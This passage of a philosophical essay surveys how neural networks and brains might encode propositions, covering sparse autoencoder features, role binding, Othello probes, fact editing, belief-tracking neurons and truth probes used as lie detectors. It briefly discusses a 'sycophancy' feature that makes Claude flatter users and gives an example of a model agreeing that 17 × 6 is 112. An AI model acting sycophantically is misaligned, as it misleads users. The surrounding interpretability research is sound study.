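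Barez and colleagues still list dead features, duplicates, splitting and instability among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders. Superposition also makes it harder to trace how features affect one another, because some apparent connections between them may only be interference. The Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that analysing a whole network may depend on whether researchers can ignore these connections.

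### The sycophancy feature

Even a stable feature with the expected effects may not represent what its label names. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is labeled "sycophancy". Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, much as a toddler can be stubborn without knowing what stubbornness is. The feature might therefore mark how the model behaves rather than a concept it uses. Chalmers allows that the model might also have the explicit goal of being sycophantic, but the results don't establish this.

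In Anthropic's published examples, the feature looks similar to a mirror neuron. It was active for passages in which someone praised another person extravagantly, and amplifying it made Claude flatter the user. But a language model processes the text it reads and the text it writes in the same way, without separate systems for watching and acting, and the earliest stage of its training trained it to continue both. The feature could represent only *extravagant praise*, with no indication of who is giving it, or it could just make flattering words more likely.

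An experimenter could tell these apart by testing the behaviour and the topic separately. A model can be sycophantic without using flattering words, for example by agreeing that 17 × 6 is 112 because the user seems sure. It can also explain what sycophancy is while bluntly correcting the user's arithmetic. A feature active only in the first case would mark the behaviour, and one active only in the second would be a better candidate for the concept. If a feature was active in both, the experimenter would have to change its activity in each case and see whether the model became less sycophantic, worse at explaining sycophancy, or both.

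## How an activation pattern could encode a whole proposition

Most of the learned features described so far concern a single thing or topic. Chalmers allows that some could correspond to whole propositions, and mentions one in Claude 3 Sonnet that seems to mark a piece of code as unsafe. But he rules out a separate feature for every proposition. A model must usually build propositions from representations of concepts, for example by combining *Australia* and *hot* into *Australia is hot*. Williams and colleagues say it is an open question how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts in neural networks.

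The simplest way to combine representations is to add their vectors. Suppose a layer with two units has these patterns for three words:

dog = (1, 2)  bites = (0, 1)  man = (3, 1)

"Dog bites man" then gives (1 + 0 + 3, 2 + 1 + 1) = (4, 4). "Man bites dog" gives the same sum, because order doesn't matter in addition. Later layers that received only (4, 4) would process both sentences identically. The sum lacks *binding*, the encoding of which item fills which role.

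### Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for structure

One remedy is to build the roles into the features. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) considers a network that represents *John loves Mary* with the three features *John-agent*, *loves* and *Mary-patient*. (The agent is the one who does something, and the patient is the one it is done to.) *Mary loves John* would activate *Mary-agent* and *John-patient* instead, so the two sentences would produce different activation patterns.

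This encoding becomes ambiguous when the network also represents that Bill hates Sally. The active features are then *John-agent*, *loves*, *Mary-patient*, *Bill-agent*, *hates* and *Sally-patient*. The same features would be active if the network represented that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Finer features such as *agent of a loving of Mary* would separate these cases, but the network would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Even the finer features would not distinguish *John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally* from *Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary*.

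Written sentences avoid the problem because they have parts that can recur in different arrangements. The word "Mary" is part of both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn think mental representations must also have such parts, called *constituents*, each with its own content. A machine that writes "A and B" as a string containing "A" can use one rule to infer the first half of any such string. A network with one node for *A and B* and another for *A* needs a separate connection for every such inference.

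Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument for constituents is that thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl also seems able to think that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from a phrase book, however, could easily know one of those sentences without the other, since each entry is independent. If the two thoughts are different arrangements of the same constituents, we would expect anyone who can think one to be able to think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that a neural network could at best be the hardware on which a language-like system of symbols runs.

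They also distinguish the structure of a content from the structure of its vehicle, the state that represents it. People can agree that the proposition *A and B* is complex while disagreeing about whether its vehicle has parts. So a researcher who decodes a structured proposition from a network has not yet shown that the network's state has the same structure.

### The tensor product

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, began his work as a response to this attack. He describes any structure as a set of *roles* and the *fillers* that occupy them, and gives a vector to each. To bind a filler f to a role r, multiply every entry of f by every entry of r. The result is their *tensor product*:

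(f ⊗ r)ᵢⱼ = fᵢrⱼ

The network then adds the products for all the roles. In this example, the agent role is (1, 1), the patient role is (1, −1), and the dog and the man have the same vectors as before. The example omits the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

| | Dog bites man | Man bites dog |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | dog ⊗ agent = (1, 1, 2, 2) | man ⊗ agent = (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Patient | man ⊗ patient = (3, −3, 1, −1) | dog ⊗ patient = (1, −1, 2, −2) |
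| Sum | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The two sums differ, and each one is enough to work out who bit whom. To find the agent in (4, −2, 3, 1), we add the first two numbers, add the last two, and halve both results. This gives (1, 2), the vector for the dog. To find the patient, we subtract the second number from the first and the fourth from the third, then halve both results. This gives (3, 1), the vector for the man.

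The method works only if the role vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning none is a weighted combination of the others. If the agent and patient roles were both (1, 1), both sentences would give (4, 4, 3, 3). Adding a third role for the verb would therefore require role vectors with at least three entries, and the layer would need six units instead of four.

If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the agent affects only the first and third units, and the patient affects only the second and fourth. Each role then has its own set of units, like a register in a computer. Smolensky treats this as a special case of his method. For example, NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had a separate group of input units for each of seven letter positions.

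Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem returns if the network adds two propositions together. For *the dog bites the man* and *the cat bites the mouse*, the agent part of the total is dog + cat and the patient part is man + mouse. The total would be the same if the dog had bitten the mouse and the cat had bitten the man. Smolensky acknowledges the general difficulty, which arises however one represents the individual bindings. But the network can repeat his method by binding each whole proposition to a further vector, such as *first event* or *second event*, before adding the results. Repeated binding can also put one proposition inside another, as in *Ana believes that the key is in the chest*. Each extra level multiplies the number of units, so four units become eight with two event vectors.

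### Whether the constituents are really there

The written sentence "dog bites man" contains the word "dog", but the tensor product (4, −2, 3, 1) does not contain the dog's vector, (1, 2), which can only be calculated from it. In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected that such a constituent is not present, so it cannot cause anything and cannot explain why thought is systematic. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor still maintained that Smolensky's solution did not work.

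The objection is weaker than it looks because recovering the dog takes only a weighted sum, which the next layer of a network computes anyway. If that layer has the right weights, the vector (1, 2) will appear there as actual activations with their own effects. Whether the dog's identity has any causal role then depends on how the rest of the network uses the pattern, which is the use condition described earlier.

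Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, finds a different fault in Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument. Nothing in it exempts networks built to imitate a conventional computer, so if it worked, even those networks could not represent structured propositions, and they plainly can. He traces the error to the assumption that a concept is always represented by the same units in the same state. In Smolensky's scheme, what the concept of the dog adds to the activation pattern depends on the dog's role in the proposition. Chalmers also trained a network to turn the distributed codes of active sentences into codes of passive ones without first extracting the words. This suggests that a network can be sensitive to structure without making the constituents explicit.

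Defenders of constituents can reply that a network *could* have been built to represent *John loves the girl* without being able to represent *the girl loves John*, so its systematicity is an accident of its design. But a conventional computer can also be programmed with a grammar that accepts the first sentence and rejects the second. *Systematicity redux* states the challenge as a dilemma in which neural network theories of the mind either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing a language of thought. The second option is not much of a problem for someone who only wants to know whether neural activity can carry propositions. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini accepts something close to it, arguing that some human neural representations have language-like structure, with parts that act as subjects and predicates and combine into the equivalent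 of sentences, but that the brain does not process them as digital symbols.

Another problem is that the code can be chosen freely. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) warn in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* that without some principled restriction on how logic maps onto a network, every network represents all possible logical knowledge. The pattern (4, −2, 3, 1) encodes *the dog bites the man* only given the vectors chosen for dogs, men and roles, and it would encode a different proposition if other vectors were chosen. Evidence for a propositional code therefore has to show that one fixed set of vectors works for new combinations, and preferably that the system uses that set.

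### Who did what to whom in the temporal lobe

In *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex* (2015), the neuroscientists Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene looked for role binding in people. In their first experiment, volunteers in a brain scanner read sentences such as "the truck hit the ball" and "the ball hit the truck". Each event also appeared in the passive voice, so the first noun was sometimes the agent and sometimes the patient. Classifiers using activity in part of the left temporal lobe could tell the two events apart better than chance, and word order alone could not explain this.

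Activity in the same region predicted how the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, responded to sentences whose emotional force depends on who does what to whom. For example, a grandfather kicking a baby is more disturbing than a baby kicking a grandfather. This correlation suggests that other parts of the brain use the information, but both regions could be responding to a signal from somewhere else.

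A second experiment found two neighbouring patches within the region. Activity in one carried information about who the agent was, and activity in the other about who the patient was. Frankland and Greene compare the patches to a computer's data registers, which would make them an instance of Smolensky's special case. Their follow-up study, *Two Ways to Build a Thought* (2020), found that the temporal region used broad roles that were the same across verbs, such as *woman as agent*, while a region of the prefrontal cortex used narrower ones, such as *woman as chaser*.

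Narrow roles would help with Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, because John would be marked as a lover and Bill as a hater, but not if John loved Mary and Bill loved Sally. The experiments did not test whether people's brains keep two such events separate, because the volunteers read about one event at a time. Scanners also measure changes in blood flow across very large numbers of neurons, so the results do not show whether single cells multiply roles and fillers in anything like Smolensky's way.

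If a mirror neuron's firing carries only the concept *grasping*, two patches like these could also supply the missing agent and object. But Frankland and Greene found them in people reading sentences, and we do not know whether monkeys have anything similar for observed actions.

### Mini-worlds and Othello

Language models allow more direct tests because researchers can change the patterns as well as decode them. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li and colleagues used texts about small invented worlds, where it is always clear which propositions are true. In Chalmers's example, a model processes "The key is in the chest" and a probe decodes whether *contains(chest, key)* is true. Other texts described beakers of coloured liquid and gave instructions such as to drain one of them. Probes could often recover an object's state after several changes,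 even though the text never stated it.

Li and colleagues also spliced activations from two versions of a beaker story, one in which the first beaker had been emptied and one in which the second had. The combined pattern should represent both beakers as empty, and the model more often continued the text with instructions that made sense if both were empty. This is evidence that the model uses the information and can combine two propositions it had not read together.

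The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and trapping a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on about 20 million randomly generated games. It was given only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3", with no board or rules, and had to predict a legal next move. Only about 0.01% of its predictions were illegal. Memorisation does not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

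To find out whether the model tracked the board, the researchers trained probes to identify the state of each square from its activations. Simple linear probes had error rates of about 20%, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. The researchers then altered activations until the probe classified a disc as the opposite colour, and compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, half of them with boards that could never arise in a real game, the predictions contained an average of about 0.1 errors, compared with about 2.6 without the intervention. For the impossible boards, the model can't have been repeating something from its training data.

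The model seems to represent whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than the disc's colour, so the content of these states may differ from Chalmers's example, *there is a black tile on e4*. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when trained to detect whose disc it was instead of its colour. A black disc gives one reading on Black's turns and the opposite reading on White's, so no linear probe for *black* can succeed on both. A more complex probe can work out the colour by combining the reading with whose turn it is.

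The original experiment could not show whether the activation pattern encoded *there is a black disc on e4* or *the player to move has a disc on e4*. The second fits better with what training rewarded, since the legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's own. It is also a proposition, so adopting it does not undermine Chalmers's broader claim.

The Othello model's representation of the board is not obviously sentence-like. The researchers trained a separate probe for each square, and a probe that worked for one square did not have to work for another. With 64 squares and three possible states for each, 192 features would cover the whole board. Because the game has so few roles (squares) and fillers (states), a network can represent the board with the kind of role-specific features that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought hopeless for language.

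### How language models bind

Ordinary text has no fixed board, so a language model has to bind entities to their attributes as it processes the text. Instead of a single vector like Smolensky's, it keeps a separate activation pattern for each token. In "Greg lives in Italy. Ana lives in France", the patterns for *Greg* and *Italy* are at different positions, and the model only needs to mark that they belong together.

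Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) that models do this by adding matching tags:

pattern at the kth name = name + bₖ
pattern at the kth country = country + cₖ

Here b₁ and c₁ mark the first pair, b₂ and c₂ the second, and so on. To answer a question about Greg, the model selects the country whose tag matches his. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags of two people, models answered as though the people had exchanged countries. The tags were largely independent of the names and countries, as systematicity requires. A model that can represent that Greg lives in Italy and Ana in France can therefore also represent that Greg lives in France and Ana in Italy.

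Feng and colleagues used this to build *propositional probes* in 2024. As Chalmers describes the method, one probe identifies the names in the text and another identifies the countries. A binding probe then compares the patterns within a small set of directions, the *binding subspace*, to determine which name goes with which country. The output is a list of propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Because the method exploits the structure of the propositions, the researchers do not have to train a new probe for every combination.

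However, the researchers supply the predicate. The probes detect that *Greg* and *Italy* belong together, and the method adds *lives in* because that is how names and countries are related in the texts it was designed for. If Greg had only written a book about Italy, the method might still output that he lives there. The probes show that the model binds a person to a place, which is a large part of the proposition but not all of it.

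Later research suggests that simple tags are only part of the mechanism. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger tested nine models on ten binding tasks, with sentences such as "Ann loves pie". Models found the right item partly by its position in the list, but this became unreliable for items in the middle of longer lists. In those cases they also used the bound word itself, such as *pie* to find *Ann*, and a direct pointer to the answer. A formula combining the three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the models' predictions. There may therefore be no single binding subspace that a probe could read in every case.

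*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, examined stories in which two characters change the contents of two containers, sometimes without seeing what the other does. The model gave each character, object and state a tag marking its order in the story, and combined the three tags in the activation pattern at the word for the state. When asked a question, the model used these tags to look back for the answer. One pattern binds all three parts, but it holds something closer to a set of addresses than to the concepts themselves. This would fit the 2026 experiments by Steele and colleagues on Anna's cup, in which the directions that supplied *blue* did not themselves mark whose belief it was.

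### Many propositions in the same weights

All these propositions were present in activations while a model processed a text. A model's weights hold what it has learned permanently, and it is harder to find a separate state for each proposition there.

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon based a radical argument on this in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 propositions, such as *dogs have fur* and *fish have scales*, as true or false. They then trained another network on the same propositions plus one more, *fish have eggs*. The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no part of the second network corresponded to the extra proposition, because every weight helped to store everything the network had learned.

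Our ordinary idea of belief seems to require beliefs to be more separate than this. Suppose Alice believes that she can send an email from her office and also that she can meet her research assistant there. She wants to do both, but we can still ask which belief made her go on this occasion. If all her beliefs were stored in the same weights, all of them would be involved every time, and the question would have no answer. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that if human memory works like their network, there are no such things as beliefs, but they did not claim that it does work that way.

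Even if beliefs are not separate in the weights, they could be separate as activation patterns. Ramsey, Stich and Garon reject this because people keep their beliefs when they are not thinking about them, whereas activation patterns come and go. They also reject the idea that a belief could be just a disposition to produce an activation pattern, because they think ordinary psychology requires beliefs to be lasting, separate causes, and dispositions are not. A dispositionalist about belief would not accept that requirement.

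Another reply is to look for separation in directions instead of single weights. For example, an invented network has two weights, (w₁, w₂), multiplies each by its own input, and adds the results. An output of 1 means *true* and 0 means *false*.

| Proposition | Input | Output with weights (0.5, 0.5) | Output with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dogs have fur* | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| *Fish have fur* | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
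| *Newts have fur* | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |

Neither weight belongs to either proposition, but changing both weights along the direction (0.5, −0.5) changes the answer about fish and leaves the answer about dogs as it was. This reply works only to the extent that the propositions' inputs do not overlap. The input for newts overlaps with the input for fish, so the network now treats "newts have fur" as true, although it was never trained on any proposition about newts. A network that stores more propositions than it has weights cannot keep them all separate in this way.

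### Locating and editing facts

Kevin Meng and colleagues tried something similar on real language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their first method, *causal tracing*, starts with a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". The researchers corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer gives that answer. They then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which ones bring "Paris" back. Apart from the last layers before the output, restoring a middle layer at the end of the subject's name usually worked best.

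They then changed the weights in one middle layer with a calculation much like the one in the table, designed to alter the layer's response to other inputs as little as possible. Afterwards the model's output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and, as Chalmers notes, included advice to fly there to see it. In tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one in about 96% of cases when the prompt was reworded. Its accuracy on related subjects fell only from about 78% to 75%.

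The edited content may still be narrower than *The Eiffel Tower is in Rome*. Chalmers describes several failures that other researchers found. The edited model does not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", although this would state the same fact in reverse order. Edits also seem to apply to words rather than concepts, so a model handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately. The edited content might instead be about language, roughly *after "The Eiffel Tower is in", the next word is "Rome"*. The advice about flights counts against that reading, but the model's failure on the reversed prompt is still evidence that it lacks the full proposition.

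In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, a method used to locate facts in a model, gave almost no indication of which layer was best to edit. An edit can succeed by overriding a fact stored elsewhere in the model, so a successful edit is not evidence that the fact was in the edited weights.

Editing only partly explains the one-way results. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Models can usually use a fact in either direction when it is in the prompt. The same model may therefore represent *A is B's mother* as a fairly general proposition in its activations but store something closer to a one-way association in its weights. This partly supports Ramsey, Stich and Garon,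 because a one-way association is not much like a belief, but it also shows that a network's weights alone are not enough to judge what it can represent.

### Maps and other states without sentence-like parts

The requirement for subjects, predicates and role binding comes from language, but the Othello model's board suggests that a network could instead represent how things are in the way a map does. A map can be right or wrong, although none of its parts is obviously a predicate.

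The philosopher Elisabeth Camp points out that maps are systematic too. Anyone who can draw a chest north of a table can draw a table north of a chest with the same two symbols. Systematicity is therefore a reason to expect representations with parts that can be rearranged, which need not be sentences. Maps can also be easier to update than sentences. A map of ten landmarks fixes all 45 distances between them, and moving one landmark updates nine of those distances at once. A system that stored each distance in a separate sentence would have to change nine sentences.

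Michael Rescorla, another philosopher, argues that maps do not attribute properties the way sentences do. A sentence that describes a chest as wooden leaves open whether the table is wooden too. But if a map marks a well in one field and leaves the next field blank, a reader may reasonably conclude that the second field has no well. This matters for decoding a map-like neural state, because inactivity at some location may carry content, whereas the absence of a sentence usually does not.

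Whether such states are propositional depends on what propositions are. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, a map's content is a proposition, the set of worlds arranged as the map shows. If propositions are made of concepts, a map may not have a proposition as its content, even though we can say in sentences what it gets right or wrong. Chalmers uses "propositional" broadly enough to include maps on either view, which is reasonable when the question is whether a neural state can represent that something is the case.

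However, a system with accurate maps may not be able to represent everything that sentences can. An ordinary map cannot show that the key is either in the chest or under the mat, or that if Ben has moved it, Ana will look in the wrong place. A map of the room also cannot show where Ana *thinks* the key is. A brain or a network could represent her belief with a second map, in which the key is still in the chest, but it would need to mark that map as Ana's, which is again a binding problem.

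## Telling beliefs and goals from bare contents

Suppose a researcher has decoded *the key is in the chest* from a language model's activations, with every item bound to the right role. The model might believe this, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it. It might also represent only that Ana believes it. To tell which, the researcher needs to know what changes this state, which conclusions the model draws from it, and what the model does because of it.

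### One content in two roles

Chalmers credits a thermostat with a goal as well as a representation of the current temperature. Suppose a digital thermostat stores two numbers, a reading that a sensor keeps updated and a target that the owner sets. The heater runs whenever the reading is below the target, and both numbers are now 65. If someone changes the target to 70, the heater comes on and warms the room until the reading reaches 70. If someone changes the reading to 70 instead, the heater stays off and the sensor soon corrects the reading.

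A probe that decoded only *70 degrees* would not distinguish the reading from the target. The reading is like a belief because it changes to fit the room, while the target is like a goal because the system changes the room to fit it. Ana's belief about the key and Ben's desire differed in direction of fit in the same way.

Beliefs also combine. A model that believes that the key is in the chest and that Ben has taken the chest to Paris should conclude that the key is in Paris. If a user needs the key, the model should suggest calling Ben, even if nobody has asked where it is. A supposition supports the same conclusion, but the model should stop relying on that conclusion once the supposition ends.

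Belief is harder to separate from *acceptance*, which means treating a proposition as settled enough to act on. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) takes this distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone who believes that a ladder is sound may rely on it to change a light bulb but not to climb onto a roof. Her evidence and her belief are the same in both cases, but the stakes change what she is willing to accept. To tell the two attitudes apart in a model, an experimenter would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse for this.

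### Three things a truth probe might detect

A probe that sorts true statements from false ones might be picking up any of these:

- whether the statement is true;
- whether the model takes it to be true;
- whether the model represents somebody else as taking it to be true.

*Paris is in France* is true, the model takes it to be true, and a character in a story would too, so a probe tested on such statements will succeed whichever of the three it detects. Testing the probe on an error that the model consistently repeats would show whether it detects what is true or what the model takes to be true. A story about a character with a mistaken belief would distinguish that character's view from the other two.

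A probe could get the truth from a model's activations even if the model itself has it wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give the example of a man who forecasts stock prices using his uncle's advice. The uncle is always wrong, so the nephew reverses everything he says and does well. The nephew's forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle buys stocks according to his own bad predictions. A probe is like the nephew because it is trained to give accurate answers, however it gets them from the model's activations.

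### Neurons that track other people's beliefs

The best evidence that single neurons carry information about someone else's beliefs comes from Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*. They recorded from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the top of the frontal lobe, in patients who were awake while surgeons implanted brain stimulators. The patients heard short stories and answered a question about each one. In one story, the patient and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and the patient moves the jar to a cupboard. The patient might then have to say where Tom thinks the jar is.

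Of 212 neurons in 11 patients, 42 responded differently to questions about beliefs than to questions about physical things, such as where the jar is in an old photograph. The patients were also asked the same question after false-belief stories and after stories in which Tom's belief was still true because the jar had stayed in place. Forty-nine neurons responded differently in the two cases, and their combined activity predicted whether Tom's belief was true or false with 78% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

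A cell that fires more when Tom is wrong need not represent that he is wrong. Jamali and colleagues ran controls that count against several rival contents:

| Control | Result | Rival content it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The patient says where the jar is in a photograph, which may be out of date | A classifier trained on Tom's beliefs is at chance (50%) | *The answer differs from how things are now* |
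| Tom leaves but watches through a window as the jar moves | The cells still separate this from a false belief (77%) | *The jar moved after Tom left* |
| The patient judges whether their own imagined belief is true | A classifier trained on others' beliefs is at chance (49%) | *Somebody's belief is false* |

The last control used imagined beliefs because nobody can hold a belief while knowing it to be false. That control also shows how these cells differ from mirror neurons. Among 112 neurons recorded in four more patients, 30 distinguished other people's true and false beliefs, 31 did so for the patient's own, and 10 did both. If the two properties were unrelated, about eight cells would have done both (30 × 31 ÷ 112), so there is little sign of a shared code for self and other.

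The controls do not rule out the rival interpretation *Tom missed something*, because in these stories someone who misses a change also ends up with a false belief. A story in which Tom had never known where the jar was would distinguish the two interpretations, since he would be ignorant without holding a false belief.

Cells could also represent that Tom's belief is false without representing what he believes. The population's activity distinguished the group of the item in question, such as containers or foods, from the others with 64% accuracy, where chance was 50%. But representing *container* falls far short of representing *Tom believes that the jar is in the cupboard*. The item was also often the answer that the patient was about to give, so the activity might have reflected preparation to say the word.

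Decoding of true and false beliefs was 72% accurate when patients answered correctly and 56% when they did not. This difference suggests that the neural activity matters for the task, but the researchers did not alter that activity to see whether the answers changed.

### Other people's beliefs in language models

In *Unveiling Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), Jamali, Ziv Williams and Jing Cai gave similar stories to language models. They found units that responded differently to true-belief and false-belief stories, and whose responses were related to how well the models answered. These units interestingly resemble the human cells, but a language model receives only words, and the two kinds of story use different words. In the jar example, one story has "move" and the other has "open". Controls like the photograph and the window are therefore just as necessary here.

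*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) adds interventions to decoding. It used linear probes to decode whether a belief was true from a character's point of view and from the point of view of someone who knew the whole story. Changing the activations along the directions found this way strongly affected the models' answers to questions about beliefs, which meets the use condition better than decoding alone. However, the paper treats what the story presents as fact as the model's own belief, the "self" in the title, and a model can keep track of what a story presents as fact without believing it.

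Steele and colleagues' experiments on Anna's cup make the labels even less certain. A probe for "Anna's belief" could succeed by reading the directions that supply *blue*, which do not mark the colour as something she believes.

### Training a probe on true and false statements

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published one of the first truth probes in 2023. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", and labelled each as true or false. A language model processed each statement, and the probe, a small neural network, learned to predict the label from the activation pattern in one of the model's layers. Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to check that what it had learned was not specific to the training topics.

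Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and the probes averaged about 80% accuracy on topics left out of their training data. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On negated scientific facts, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing.

We would expect some of this from a probe that ignores the word "not". If such a probe classifies 82% of ordinary statements correctly and gives their negations the same reading, it will classify only 18% of the negations correctly. The real probes' accuracy fell between that and chance. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised their accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

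More varied training data would help, but Levinstein and Herrmann think it cannot solve the whole problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and settled truths are also easy to check online, found in textbooks and widely believed. A probe that detected *true and easily verified* would pass every test made from such statements, but it might fail on the controversial or unknown cases for which people most want a truth probe.

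### Looking for consistency instead of truth

Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether with *contrast-consistent search*, which they introduced in 2022. It uses pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probe gives each a number p between 0 and 1, and training reduces the average over all pairs of

L = [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

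The first term, the *consistency loss*, is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second, the *confidence loss*, stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Neither term depends on which statement is true.

Three invented probes show what this formula rewards:

| Probe | p("The earth is flat") | p("The earth is not flat") | Loss |
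|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks truth | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Detects the absence of "not" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Always answers 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The formula cannot distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects the absence of "not". To reduce this risk, Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to hide which statement in each pair was negated. They reported accuracy above 80% for many datasets and models. Their probes were also slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This could mean that a model sometimes represents the truth but outputs something else, or that the probe extracts information from the activations that the model doesn't use.

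When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple facts and their negations, the adjustment did not work. In one layer of LLaMA 30b, the probe's average output was 0.99 for ordinary statements and 0.01 for negated ones, whether or not they were true. The loss was very low, but accuracy was 57%. Even a useless probe scores at least 50%, because the method does not determine which end of the scale means *true*.

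A stricter test of consistency would rule out a "not" detector, but other properties would still pass. For example, the probability that a statement is *true and commonly believed* and the probability that it is *false or not commonly believed* also add up to 1. The probe's outputs aren't the model's credences either, because training pushes them towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model may be. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 would have a loss of 0.16.

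### Two directions for truth

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used an even simpler probe in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They computed a direction by subtracting the average activation pattern for false statements from the average for true ones. They found that the direction for statements about cities could differ from the direction for negated statements about the same cities.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They proposed that models have a general truth direction and another direction whose sign flips when a statement is negated. In an invented version, the first number in each pattern is the general signal and the second is the one that flips:

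| Statement | Pattern | Reading along (1, 2) | Reading along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, ordinary | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, ordinary | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

For ordinary statements, subtracting the false average from the true average gives (2, 4), which is in the same direction as (1, 2). A probe along this direction classifies every ordinary statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Training on both kinds gives (1, 0), which classifies all four cases correctly. This would explain how a probe can do worse than chance on negations even though the model has a usable signal for truth.

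### Four standards for belief

How much would such a direction need to do to count as a belief? The philosophers behind the tests with negation return to this question in Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: what the probe decodes should be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
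- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs should be roughly consistent, work for combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when a sentence is reworded.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of decoding should work across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the representation, in the way it would rely on a belief, when deciding what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even though beliefs can be false. They compare the problem to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We have to assume that she is right about whether it is raining before we can discover that she is wrong about something else. They also admit that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model might track truth in a different way for every subject, but then nobody could use a probe to identify its beliefs about a new one.

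Marks and Tegmark's truth direction is accurate on simple facts. Its coherence is mixed because it has trouble with negation, although training on both affirmative and negated statements helps.

There is some evidence that models use these representations. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true or false, and shifting its activations along the truth direction changed its answers. But that task asks about truth explicitly, and beliefs should also affect answers to questions that don't mention truth. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If shifting *umbrellas keep people dry* towards *false* made the model recommend the newspaper, that would be much better evidence that it uses the representation as a belief.

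Uniformity has proved a serious problem, because a probe that works across many topics can still fail when the model is playing a role.

### Role-play and obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three language models answer questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They define a model's *default belief* as what it consistently says in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, and ask whether probes still detect this when the model is in character.

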